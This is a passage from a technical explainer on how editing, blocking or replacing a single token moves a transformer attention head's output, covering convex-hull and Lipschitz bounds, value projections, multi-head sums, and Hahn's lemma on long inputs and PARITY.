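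Williams took the idea from earlier work on the output layers of older language models, where words with interior vectors could never get a high probability. Researchers expected that problem to fade in high dimensions, where vectors are less likely to be interior, but Williams argues that attention heads remain at risk because each uses few dimensions. For a short input to BERT-base, the protection is probably negligible, because the five other keys in the example sentence span at most four dimensions out of 64, and a new key would have to land exactly in that space to be interior.

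### The example worked through

The next table applies the formulas to replacing the first of the four tokens. The replacement has a value of zero and a logit higher by $\ln 2$, which doubles the token's odds from 0.4 : 0.6 to 0.8 : 0.6.

| Edit | $\beta_i$ | New output | Shift | Length | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the value | 0.4 | (−0.20, 0.20) | (−0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Block attention | 0 | (−0.33, 0.33) | (−0.53, 0.13) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
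| Replace | 0.571 | (−0.14, 0.14) | (−0.34, −0.06) | 0.35 | 1.14 |

The replacement has the largest bound and the smallest shift. Its weight is high, but its value lies at the centre of the square, close to where the output already was. If the new value were $(-1, 0)$ with the same weight, the shift would be 0.92. The bound would still be 1.14, because it uses the same $D$ wherever the new value falls. We can tighten the bound by putting the actual distances into the rearranged formula from the proof, instead of replacing both with $D$. For the value at the centre, this lowers it from 1.14 to 0.48.

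A replacement with a large weight can even leave the output exactly where it was. This happens when the two terms of the shift formula cancel:

$$\beta_i (v_i' - r) = \alpha_i (v_i - r)$$

The output stays the same only if the new value lies on the line from $r$ to the old value, with its distance from $r$ reduced by the same factor that the weight rose. In the example that point is $(0.6, 0.1)$, which with a weight of 0.571 returns the output to $(0.2, 0.2)$. The head then gives the same result at this position for two different inputs, so a shift of zero doesn't prove that the head ignores the token.

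Words that the tokeniser splits into pieces call for the version of the formula with several tokens. Zhang and colleagues show that blocking a set $J$ of tokens with total weight $P_J$ shifts the output by

$$\Delta o = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} \alpha_j (o - v_j)}{1 - P_J}$$

The shift from blocking several tokens together is not the sum of their separate shifts. Blocking the first token of the example moves the output by 0.55, but blocking the first and third together moves it by only 0.36, because their values point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Complete cancellation is impossible when the differences $o - v_j$ have at least some direction in common. Zhang and colleagues found that they did in 76.5 to 91.2 per cent of the combinations of layer, head and query in three long-context language models. The test covered only tokens that were candidates for eviction, and the alignment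 was typically weak.

### When the bound is close

For blocked attention, the true shift divided by the bound is $\|r - v_i\| / D$. This ratio reaches 1 only if $r$ is the full diameter $D$ away from $v_i$, which requires all the other values to coincide. With two tokens, the bound is always exact. The bound is loose when the other values lie on different sides of $v_i$, so that their average $r$ is close to it. If $r = v_i$, the shift is zero however large the weight.

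A replacement that raises the weight reaches the bound when the old value equals $r$ and the new value is a full diameter away from it. Such an edit replaces a word similar to the rest of the sentence with one unlike any of it.

Real value vectors are probably in between. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured them in LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models. Leaving aside attention sinks, the values within a head had similar lengths. The median cosine between two of them was about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral, close to a right angle, and about 0.4 in Gemma. If we idealise this and assume that all values have the same length and every pair has the same cosine, then every pair is exactly $D$ apart and

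$$\|r - v_i\| = D \sqrt{\frac{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j^2}{2}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_i}$$

The sum of squares is close to 0 when many other tokens share the weight evenly and close to 1 when one of them has nearly all of it. The true shift is therefore always between 71 and 100 per cent of the bound, and the cosine drops out of the calculation. The estimate is optimistic, since one unusually distant pair of values raises $D$ for every token. The models were also decoders, and encoders may not have the same geometry.

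Attention sinks are an exception. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sinks' values were 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value in the same head, and pointed slightly away from the others. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value one tenth of the typical length $C$, and that the remaining weight goes to one ordinary token whose value has length $C$ and is at a right angle to the sink's. Zeroing the sink's value moves the output by $0.09C$. Blocking the sink moves it by $0.90C$, ten times as far, and makes the output about seven times longer, because the ordinary token's weight rises from 0.1 to 1.

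If $D$ is large only because of one stray value, a variance may give a tighter bound. Tzachristas and colleagues also prove a bound that, for one blocked token, reads

$$\|\Delta o\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}}\; \sqrt{\sum_j \alpha_j \|v_j - o\|^2}$$

In the example it gives 0.78, slightly better than 0.80. Its square exceeds the square of the true shift by exactly $\alpha_i$ times the variance of the other values around $r$. An outlying value with a tiny weight adds little to that variance, though it could double $D$.

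*ValueDiff* (2026) combines the diameter with a measure of how uneven the attention is:

$$\|\Delta o\| \le \frac{\frac{1}{n} + \eta}{1 - \frac{1}{n} - \eta} \left( s_i + \frac{\eta}{2} D \right), \qquad \eta = \sum_j \left| \alpha_j - \tfrac{1}{n} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the distance from $v_i$ to the unweighted mean of the values, not a logit. The bound doesn't use the token's own weight, and it is exact when attention is uniform. In the four-token example, $\eta = 0.4$ and the bound is 2.6, which is worse than the trivial bound $D = 2$. The bound suits models whose attention is close to uniform.

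### Comparison with a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound for the same head uses quite different quantities. Oba, Bollegala and colleagues (2026), in *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding*, derive one for models that write text by filling in masked positions over many passes. If no input vector is longer than $R$, their bound for one edited token is

$$\|\Delta o\| \le \|W^V\| \left( 1 + \frac{\|W^Q\|\, \|W^K\|\, n R^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}} \right) \|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|$$

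where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Set all three of these norms to 1 for illustration, and take BERT-base's sizes, $d_k = 64$ and normalised vectors of length 27.7. For a six-token input the constant is 289. The values are then at most 27.7 long, so $D$ is at most 55.4. The hull bound is the smaller one whenever the edit moves the input vector by more than 0.19, even if the edited token has all the weight. That is less than 1 per cent of the vector's length, and swapping one word for another will normally move it much further.

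For very small edits, the Lipschitz bound is better because it shrinks to zero as the edit does, while $\max(\alpha_i, \beta_i) D$ does not. It also allows for a change in the query. Oba and colleagues describe their result as deliberately conservative and use it to justify their method's design, not to predict actual errors. The factor $n$ in their bound comes from inequalities that hold for any set of logits. The hull argument avoids that factor because editing one token under a fixed query changes only one logit.

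### Small shifts and short outputs

All the bounds so far are absolute lengths. Whether a shift is large also depends on the length of the output, which can be much shorter than the values it averages. If 100 tokens have equal weights and values of length $C$ at right angles to one another, the output has length $0.1C$. Blocking one token, which has 1 per cent of the weight, moves the output by $0.01C$, or 10 per cent of the output's length.

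*MomentKV* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in language models. Even when evicted tokens held only a small share of the weight, the error averaged over 20 per cent of the output's length, because the average of the evicted values was nearly at a right angle to the average of the kept ones. The paper concludes that this difference in direction, rather than the evicted weight, is the main source of error. *ForesightKV* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from its own bound and recommends removing as little attention weight as possible for any single query. Both can be true because the weight limits the absolute shift, while the direction and length of the output determine how much that shift matters. In the four-token example, the output has a length of only 0.28, so blocking the first token moves it by almost twice its length.

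### What happens outside the single head

The bound applies to one head in one layer. An edit shifts the output of every head, and each head has its own weights and its own $D$. The layer concatenates these outputs, so the squared length of the combined shift is the sum of the squared lengths of the heads' shifts. The output projection then stretches or shrinks the combined shift.

At the CLS position in the first layer, the residual connection adds the same starting vector before and after the edit, so it doesn't alter the shift. It does make the vector being shifted longer, and normalisation then rescales the sum. At the edited position, the residual connection adds the change in the token's vector directly to the output, whatever the attention weights are. The query there also changes, so every weight changes and only the cruder bound $D$ applies to the head's output.

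Deletion also needs a correction. Because it renumbers the later tokens, it acts like one block and several small replacements. The sum of their separate bounds could easily exceed $D$.

From the second layer on, the query at the CLS position also moves, and $r$ is no longer fixed. Applying the hull argument again at every layer doesn't solve this. *Attention-Based Clustering* (2020) proves that repeated averaging keeps all vectors inside the previous hull, but only for a simplified head with no residual connection, whose values are the token vectors themselves. In a trained encoder, the edit can also change the other tokens. The vision transformers that Lu and colleagues studied had substitute sinks in a rough order of priority, and a substitute took over only after the experimenters had blocked enough of the tokens ahead of it. A formula that holds the other tokens fixed would include the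 loss of the first sink but not the effect of its replacement.

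## What do the learned projections do to the shift?

The bound $\max(\alpha_i, \beta_i)\,D$ uses distances between value vectors, but an edit acts on token vectors. The value matrix $W^V$ connects the two. In BERT-base it turns a token vector of 768 numbers into a value vector of 64. Because it is linear, it turns any weighted average of token vectors into the same weighted average of values:

$$W^V \Big( \sum_j \alpha_j x_j \Big) = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

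The convex hull of the values is therefore a 64-dimensional projection of the convex hull of the token vectors. The head's output lies in this projection, so two token vectors can be far apart and still have values so close together that the output can move very little between them.

### The diameter after projection

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $\sigma_1$, is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If $D_x$ is the largest distance between two token vectors, then

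$$D \le \sigma_1(W^V)\, D_x$$

A bias in the value projection makes no difference, because it cancels when we subtract one value from another.

The two sides can be far apart. Suppose a value matrix keeps the first of two coordinates and drops the second, and three tokens have vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Then $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $D_x$ is just over 10, but the values are 0, 1 and 0, so $D = 1$. The two most distant vectors differ almost entirely in the coordinate that the matrix drops.

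In BERT-base, a difference in a random direction has on average 64/768 of its squared length in the directions that one head's value matrix keeps. If all 64 singular values are equal, the matrix scales the difference's length by about $0.29\,\sigma_1$, so the bound is about 3.5 times too large. For a matrix of independent random entries, whose singular values vary, the bound is about 4.5 times too large.

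Trained matrices and the differences between words aren't random, though. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared trained weight matrices with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the singular values of large random matrices. Late in training, Pythia's value matrices developed singular values well above the random range, and a block near the output had more of them than a block near the input. The directions that these matrices stretched most also overlapped strongly with directions in which the token vectors vary. Training thus raises $\sigma_1$ and also brings $D$ closer to the bound, because real differences between tokens point partly along the strongest directions. The paper shows this overlap for the value matrices of Pythia and Llama, both decoders.

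There is less evidence for encoders. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) reports singular values for the combined value and output projections of randomly chosen heads in BERT-base. In every sampled head, the largest was at least 1.8 times the smallest. The Marchenko-Pastur formula gives a ratio of about 1.8 for a random 64 by 768 matrix, so a head at the low end of the reported range stretches its 64 directions fairly evenly.

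Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-PEFT Probing*, measured the query, key and value matrices in the vision encoders of InternVL2-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 across a model's layers, so their results show how layers compare but don't give the value of $\sigma_1$ that the bound needs. They also disturbed the outputs of these projections and recorded how far test scores fell. A random linear map followed by ReLU lowered InternVL2-1B's score on a visual reasoning test by 15.8 points when applied to the middle third of the layers, and by 4.5 points when applied to the last third. Layers with larger norms usually withstood the disturbances better, so a larger $\sigma_1$ doesn't mark a layer as fragile, even though it permits a larger shift.

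The other factor, $D_x$, is also easy to overestimate. Two normalised vectors of length 27.7 could be up to 55.4 apart. But the learned gain changes their length, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors entering BERT's layers have an average length of about 20. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) report in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that token vectors tend to point in similar directions. Two vectors of length 20 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 9 apart. After the value and output projections, the vectors pointed in much more varied directions, especially in the first layers, so the projections probably weaken what the tokens have in common more than their differences.

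### Changes that one head can't register

A 64 by 768 matrix has rank at most 64, so its outputs span at most 64 dimensions. Its null space, the set of vectors it sends to zero, has at least 704 dimensions. If the change an edit makes to a token's vector lies entirely in the null space of $W^V$, the value vector does not change.

The edit could still change the token's logit. For a fixed query, the change is

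$$\delta = \frac{q_t \cdot W^K(\tilde{x}_i - x_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The token's vector affects the head's output at position $t$ through only 65 numbers, 64 for the value and one for the logit. We could therefore change the vector in at least 703 independent directions without changing this output.

Twelve heads together use 780 such numbers, which is more than 768, so there may be no direction that escapes all of them. The difference between two real words is also unlikely to fall exactly into even one head's null space. The rank limit usually shortens a change, and a different part of the change survives in each head.

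### The value route and the query-key route

An edited token can influence the output by changing what the head averages or by changing how much the token counts. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe the two routes with a pair of matrices from earlier work:

$$W_{OV} = W^O W^V, \qquad W_{QK} = (W^Q)^\top W^K$$

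Here $W^O$ is the head's own part of the output projection. The first matrix determines what information moves between positions, and the second determines where it comes from. The shift formula for a replacement separates in the same way:

$$\Delta o = \underbrace{\alpha_i (v_i' - v_i)}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{(\beta_i - \alpha_i)(v_i - r)}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{(\beta_i - \alpha_i)(v_i' - v_i)}_{\text{both together}}$$

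If only the key changes, $v_i' = v_i$ and just the middle term remains. In the four-token example, raising the first token's logit by $\ln 2$ raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.571. The vector $v_i - r$ is $(1.33, -0.33)$, which has length 1.37, so the output moves by $0.171 \times 1.37 = 0.24$. The table compares this edit with one that only sets the value to zero and one that does both.

| What changes | Shift | Length |
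|---|---|---|
| Value only | (−0.40, 0) | 0.40 |
| Key only | (0.23, −0.06) | 0.24 |
| Value and key | (−0.34, −0.06) | 0.35 |

The first two rows sum to $(-0.17, -0.06)$. The remaining $(-0.17, 0)$ in the last row comes from the third term, because the higher weight now falls on the new value instead of the old one.

A key-only edit also has a limited range, because it can only move the output along the line between $r$ and $v_i$. In the example, raising the logit moves the output by less than 0.82, however high it goes. Lowering it moves the output by less than 0.55, the shift that blocking would produce. The value route has no such limit of its own, since doubling the change in the value doubles the shift.

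Which route matters more for real words depends on how the differences between those words line up with the two matrices. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compared the query-key matrices of five decoders with their logits on real text. In the three models with 128-dimensional heads, capturing most of the variance took 66 to 75 components for the matrices but only 10 or 11 for the logits. Replacing a token would then change the logits mostly through a few directions, even though the matrix could respond to many more. Vision encoders seem to vary. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a few modes of interaction dominate each head in a standard vision transformer, while the singular values fall off more slowly in DINOv2.

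### Adding up the heads

The output projection joins the heads. If $W^O_h$ is the block of it that multiplies head $h$, the layer's attention output is a sum over heads:

$$a = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^O_h\, o^{(h)}$$

Each term lies in the projected hull of one head's values. The sum therefore lies in the set of all points that we can reach by adding one point from each projected hull. An edit moves each term by at most the single-head bound times the norm of its block, so

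$$\|\Delta a\| \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|W^O_h\|\, \max(\alpha_h, \beta_h)\, D_h$$

where $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$ are the edited token's old and new weights in head $h$. As before, the edit must leave the queries at this position unchanged.

The bound is exact only if all the heads move the output in the same direction. If one head moves it by $(1, 0)$ and another by $(-0.8, 0)$, the total shift has length 0.2, but the bound is at least 1.8. Twelve shifts of length $m$ at right angles to one another add up to a shift of length $\sqrt{12}\,m$, or about $3.5m$, while the bound is at least $12m$.

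Heads can also cancel completely. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) simplifies attention layers by merging heads whose query-key matrices are identical. Such heads give every token the same weight, so one head with the sum of their projected value matrices can replace them. If that sum is zero, the heads contribute nothing to the layer for any input and can be dropped, yet each would add a positive term to the bound.

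We can tighten the bound by measuring each hull's diameter after the output projection, as the largest distance between the vectors $W^O_h v_j$, instead of multiplying $D_h$ by the norm of the block. This helps when the largest difference between values lies in a direction that $W^O_h$ shrinks. It doesn't account for cancellation between heads, which depends on the directions of the shifts as well as their lengths.

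Those directions are probably not independent. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that only 74.7 per cent of the singular values of a layer's attention outputs exceeded 1 per cent of the largest, compared with all of them for the feed-forward outputs. The output projection lowered the effective rank further. When the heads' outputs share fewer directions, they are more likely to reinforce or cancel one another, so the right-angle estimate of $3.5m$ could be too low or too high.

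### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a measure of a token's contribution that combines its weight with its projected value. They define

$$f(x_j) = W^O (W^V x_j + b^V)$$

where $b^V$ is the value bias, and measure the length $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$. For one head, this is exactly how far the layer's output moves when we zero the token's value, bias included. For several heads they add the vectors before taking the length, $\big\|\sum_h \alpha_j^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j)\big\|$, which takes cancellation into account.

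*Attention Is Not Only a Weight* measured the length of the projected vectors $f(x)$ in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length typically varied by 22 per cent around its mean, and in one head of the second layer it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Separator tokens received large attention weights but contributed little, because their projected vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. Rare words had longer projected vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), but word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight. Replacing a common word with a rare one will therefore tend to lengthen the projected vector at that position.

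Newer bidirectional models also give high attention weight to tokens with short value vectors. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two language models that generate text by filling in masked positions. The value vectors of attention sinks had an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.60 and 7.79 for other tokens.

The measure corresponds to value zeroing, so it has the same weaknesses. Every token's score depends on whatever the values have in common, and a token with a low score, such as an attention sink, may still be unsafe to block.

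Ferrando and colleagues object that a vector's length ignores its direction and can be dominated by a few unusually large coordinates. Their method, ALTI, measures the distance from a token's weighted, projected vector to the layer's attention output, after the residual connection and normalisation. The closer the two are, the more credit the token gets. ALTI sums the absolute differences over the coordinates, which reduces the influence of the large ones.

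The two measures can disagree about which token contributes most. In the four-token example, again leaving out the residual connection and normalisation, the weighted values are $(0.4, 0)$, $(0, 0.3)$, $(-0.2, 0)$ and $(0, -0.1)$, and the output is $(0.2, 0.2)$. By length, the first token contributes most. ALTI assigns it zero, because subtracting its vector leaves $(-0.2, 0.2)$, which is as long as the original output, and attributes the whole output to the second token. Zeroing or blocking the first token nevertheless moves the output furthest, so length is the better guide here to the size of a shift. Ferrando and colleagues had a different purpose for ALTI, and in their tests on three encoders, deleting the tokens it ranked highest lowered a classifier's confidence more than deleting those that gradient-based methods ranked highest.

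### Weights that the output doesn't determine

Different attention weights can produce the same output. In the four-token example, the weights 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 also average the corners of the square to $(0.2, 0.2)$. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that this is the normal situation for long inputs. With $n$ tokens and values of $d_v$ numbers, the changes to the weights that leave both the output and the sum of the weights alone form a space with a dimension of at least

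$$n - d_v - 1$$

whenever this number is positive. Softmax weights are never zero, so we can always take a small enough step in this space without making any weight negative. In BERT-base, $d_v = 64$, and the problem appears from 66 tokens on. At the model's maximum input of 512 tokens, a length that *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) also uses, the space has at least 447 dimensions.

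The paper proposes removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and interpreting the rest, which it calls effective attention. In BERT, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as inputs got longer. The middle-layer peak in attention to separators disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators have short projected vectors.

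Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the proof ignores a constraint on alternative weights, which must also come from some set of queries and keys. The logits for all positions form an $n$ by $n$ matrix whose rank can't exceed the key dimension, 64 in BERT-base, so the head can't produce every alternative. They conclude that the weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, but still not always unique. They suggest giving the values as many dimensions as the token vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them. *Finite Probes Suffice* covers the simplest case of this, a single head with a square value matrix of full rank $d$. Its procedure feeds in $d + 1$ chosen vectors and solves for the attention weights exactly.

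The shift caused by an edit depends on the particular attention weights the network computed, even if the output doesn't reveal them. Blocking the first token of the example moves the output by 0.55 under the original weights and by 0.44 under the alternative ones, although both sets give the same output before blocking. Effective attention can therefore mislead us about edits. It assigns the first two tokens the same value, 0.1, but blocking the second moves the output by only 0.35. To predict a shift, we should use the raw weights together with the value vectors.

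### Projections after pooling

Many models apply one more learned map after pooling. BERT's standard pooler passes the final CLS vector through a square matrix and a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1:

$$u = \tanh(W_P h_1 + b_P), \qquad \Delta u \approx \mathrm{diag}(1 - u^2)\, W_P\, \Delta h_1$$

The approximation holds for small shifts. For shifts of any size, $\|\Delta u\| \le \sigma_1(W_P)\,\|\Delta h_1\|$, because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1.

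The matrix can reverse which of two edits produces the larger shift. Suppose it multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1. The shifts $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ have the same length, but they become $(3, 0.01)$ and $(0.3, 0.1)$, so the first is now more than nine times as long as the second.

The hyperbolic tangent can then remove most of the shift that remains after the matrix is applied. A coordinate that goes from 0 to 0.5 before the function goes from 0 to 0.46 after it, but one that goes from 3 to 3.5 rises by only 0.003. The same edit can therefore change the output noticeably for one sentence and very little for another, depending on how far the sentence's coordinates already are from zero.

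Contrastive training, which often adds a projection head, pulls together the vectors of two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes apart those of different items. If the two versions differ by a missing word or patch, the training rewards a projection that shrinks the directions in which such edits move the vector. Some methods discard the head afterwards and use the encoder's own vector, in which the shift may still be large. CLIP keeps its projection, which in ViT-L/14 maps 1,024 numbers to 768 and so erases at least 256 dimensions of possible shift. CLIP then compares only the directions of the projected vectors. When we report how far an edit moves a pooled representation, we therefore need to specify whether we measured the shift before or after the last projection.

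## Does one token matter less in a longer input?

The attention weights at any position sum to one, so with $n$ tokens the average weight is $1/n$. Blocking token $i$ moves a head's output by at most $\alpha_i D$, where $D$ is the hull's diameter, so this bound averages $D/n$ over all tokens, whatever the logits are. In a 500-token input, blocking a token chosen at random moves the output by at most 0.2 per cent of $D$ on average.

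This simple argument has three gaps. It doesn't rule out one token keeping a large weight however long the input gets. It doesn't cover replacement, because the new word can take far more weight than the old one had. And it applies only to a single layer. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) contains a proof that closes all three gaps, provided the logits stay within fixed limits.

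### Hahn's lemma

In an encoder with a fixed number of layers and fixed parameters, replacing one token of an input of length $n$ moves the final vector at any other position by at most $c/n$ (Hahn, Lemma 5). The constant $c$ depends on the parameters and the number of layers but not on $n$. Hahn reads the output at a special last token, but the argument also holds for a CLS token at the front.

The proof assumes that every vector in the network has norm at most $F$, where $F$ doesn't depend on input length. All logits then lie between $-A$ and $A$ for some $A$. The proof also assumes that the part of each layer after attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

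Bounded logits limit how much attention one token can get. Its weight is largest when its own logit is $A$ and every other logit is $-A$:

$$\alpha_i \le \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

The rest is an induction over the layers. Write $\Delta x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the change in the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The claim is that each layer has a constant $c_\ell$ with

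$$\|\Delta x_i^{(\ell)}\| \le c_\ell, \qquad \|\Delta x_t^{(\ell)}\| \le \frac{c_\ell}{n} \quad \text{for } t \ne i$$

Before the first layer, only the edited token's vector has changed. Suppose that after some layer, the edited token's vector has changed by a constant amount and every other vector by only order $1/n$. In the next layer, another position $t$ gives the edited token a weight of order $1/n$, so that token contributes a change of order $1/n$ to the average at $t$. The other vectors have nearly all the weight, but because each has changed by only order $1/n$, their combined contribution is also of order $1/n$. The residual connection adds the change that position $t$ already had, also of order $1/n$, and the feed-forward network multiplies the total by at most a constant, so the change at $t$ remains of order $1/n$. At the edited position, the residual connection carries the original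 change forward, so the change there doesn't shrink with $n$.

For example, suppose each layer adds the average of all the vectors to every vector, and an edit moves one starting vector by 1 in an input of 100 tokens. After the first layer, the other vectors have moved by 0.01 and the edited one by 1.01. The average has then moved by 0.02, so after the second layer the other vectors have moved by 0.03. With 1,000 tokens, the other vectors have moved by 0.001 after the first layer and 0.003 after the second. The second layer triples the shift in both inputs, but the shift is still ten times smaller in the longer one.

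The lemma doesn't cover deletion, because the renumbering can change nearly every starting vector by a constant amount, and then the induction can't begin.

### A missing term in the proof

The induction step above considers only how the vectors change. The attention weights also change, and Hahn's proof leaves this out. For the average $b_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} x_j$ that a head computes at position $t$, it displays the inequality

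$$\|b_t' - b_t\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{tj} \|x_j' - x_j\|$$

where the primes mark the edited input. This would be correct if both inputs had the same weights. But changing one logit changes all the weights. The full difference has two parts:

$$b_t' - b_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj}(x_j' - x_j) + \sum_j (\alpha_{tj}' - \alpha_{tj})\, x_j'$$

The displayed inequality bounds the first sum and omits the second. We can bound the second in two steps, for any position $t$ other than the edited one.

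We first change only the edited token's logit. The token's weight is at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$ before and after, so it changes by at most that much. The other weights together change by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the absolute changes sum to at most $2e^{2A}/(n-1)$.

Then change the other logits. Each is a product of a query and a key that are bounded and, by the induction hypothesis, have moved by order $1/n$. The largest change in these logits, $\varepsilon$, is therefore also of order $1/n$. When no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the absolute changes in the softmax weights sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Since no vector is longer than $F$, the missing term satisfies

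$$\Big\| \sum_j (\alpha_{tj}' - \alpha_{tj})\, x_j' \Big\| \le F \left( \frac{2e^{2A}}{n-1} + \varepsilon \right)$$

and this too is of order $1/n$. The lemma survives with a larger constant.

The second step depends on measuring the change in the weights by the sum of their absolute changes. The softmax constant of 1/2 that Luo and colleagues give is for Euclidean length. If $n$ logits each move by $\varepsilon$, their combined change has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so the weights can move by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}/2$ in Euclidean length. Converting that to a sum of absolute changes can multiply it by up to another $\sqrt{n}$. The resulting bound, $n\varepsilon/2$, would not be enough because it doesn't shrink as the input grows.

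The proof has a larger omission at the edited position. It treats the change in the attention average there as vanishing for long inputs, but the query at that position changes, so all its attention weights can change by a constant amount. However, the induction only requires the change at the edited position to stay bounded, and two vectors of length at most $F$ are at most $2F$ apart.

### How long is long enough?

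The lemma describes the limit as $n$ grows, and the factor $e^{2A}$ determines how long an input must be before the decline sets in. For $A = 5$ this factor is about 22,000, so the bound $e^{2A}/(n-1)$ on a single weight falls below 1 only for inputs of more than about 22,000 tokens, while BERT accepts at most 512. The table gives the largest weight one token can have, computed from the exact expression.

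| Logits between | $n = 16$ | $n = 512$ | $n = 8{,}192$ | $n = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.00007 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Each token's attention weight falls quickly as the input gets longer if the logits lie between −1 and 1, but if they range from −5 to 5, one token in a full-length BERT input can still have 98 per cent of the weight.

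BERT's weights allow even larger logits. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, combined the typical length of token vectors in pretrained BERT and GPT-2 with the eigenvalues of the query-key matrices. Their figures imply that vectors of that length could produce logits of at least 100 or so. For $A = 100$, the factor $e^{2A}$ is about $10^{87}$. Real words may not produce such vectors, so the logits on actual text may be far smaller, but a guarantee based only on the size of the weights and vectors has to cover the large logits too. Hahn's constant also grows multiplicatively with each layer.

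Hahn doesn't treat the lemma as conclusive evidence about practical models. He notes that for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that solves the problems in his paper perfectly up to that length. He also cites studies which found that attention in trained transformers often concentrates on one or a few positions. A token that gets such attention can matter as much in an input of 500 tokens as in one of 20.

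The spread of the logits matters here, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the weights. Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, similarly tie the stability of softmax to this spread, with a wider spread making the weights less stable when the input changes. They argue that attending only to the highest-scoring tokens can narrow the spread and so stabilize softmax. That doesn't make each token matter less, because fewer tokens then share the same total weight.

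### PARITY

Hahn used the lemma to show what transformers can't do. His main example is PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes whether a string belongs to the set. But by the lemma, flipping one bit of a long string barely moves the encoder's output. A classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant must then give nearly the same probability to the two strings, although their labels are opposite.

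Hahn studies this in next-symbol prediction. A random process emits bits and may stop only after an even number of 1s, so predicting whether the string can end requires the parity of the number of 1s so far. He proves that as the strings grow, the transformer's cross-entropy, a measure of error that takes confidence into account, approaches that of a model that ignores the preceding bits. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a state, can solve the task by storing the current parity and flipping it at every 1, so the first bit affects the last state as much as the final bit does.

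The same reasoning applies to matching brackets. If we change one opening bracket from round to square, its matching closing bracket must change too, however far away it is. Hahn shows that the transformer's cross-entropy on strings with two kinds of bracket stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount.

Hahn's results differ for hard attention, where each head puts all its weight on the token with the highest logit, so length doesn't dilute that token. A hard-attention transformer can recognise strings made up only of 1s, because one head can attend to a single 0 among a million 1s. It still fails on PARITY. Hahn proves that fixing a small share of the bits in the right way draws the heads' attention to those bits. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits at any length, so in a long input most of them have no effect.

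The lemma limits confidence and doesn't by itself limit accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that classifies PARITY correctly at every length. Its first layer averages the input to get the fraction of 1s. A feed-forward network then marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s, and two heads in the second layer check whether that position is odd or even. For an even number of tokens $n$, including the CLS token, and $k$ 1s, the final score is

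$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\, \frac{2 \tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The sign is always right, but the score shrinks even faster than the lemma requires. With $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004.

In theory, layer normalisation can get round the lemma. If the small constant $\epsilon$ in its denominator is zero, normalisation stretches even a tiny difference to a fixed size, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the lemma doesn't apply. Chiang and Cholak use this to make the cross-entropy of their PARITY transformer as low as they like. But every implementation they know of sets $\epsilon$ above zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a gain of 1, normalisation can multiply a difference by at most 1,000, so the lemma applies again. That is still a large factor, but only a vector whose numbers are all nearly equal would be amplified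 that much.

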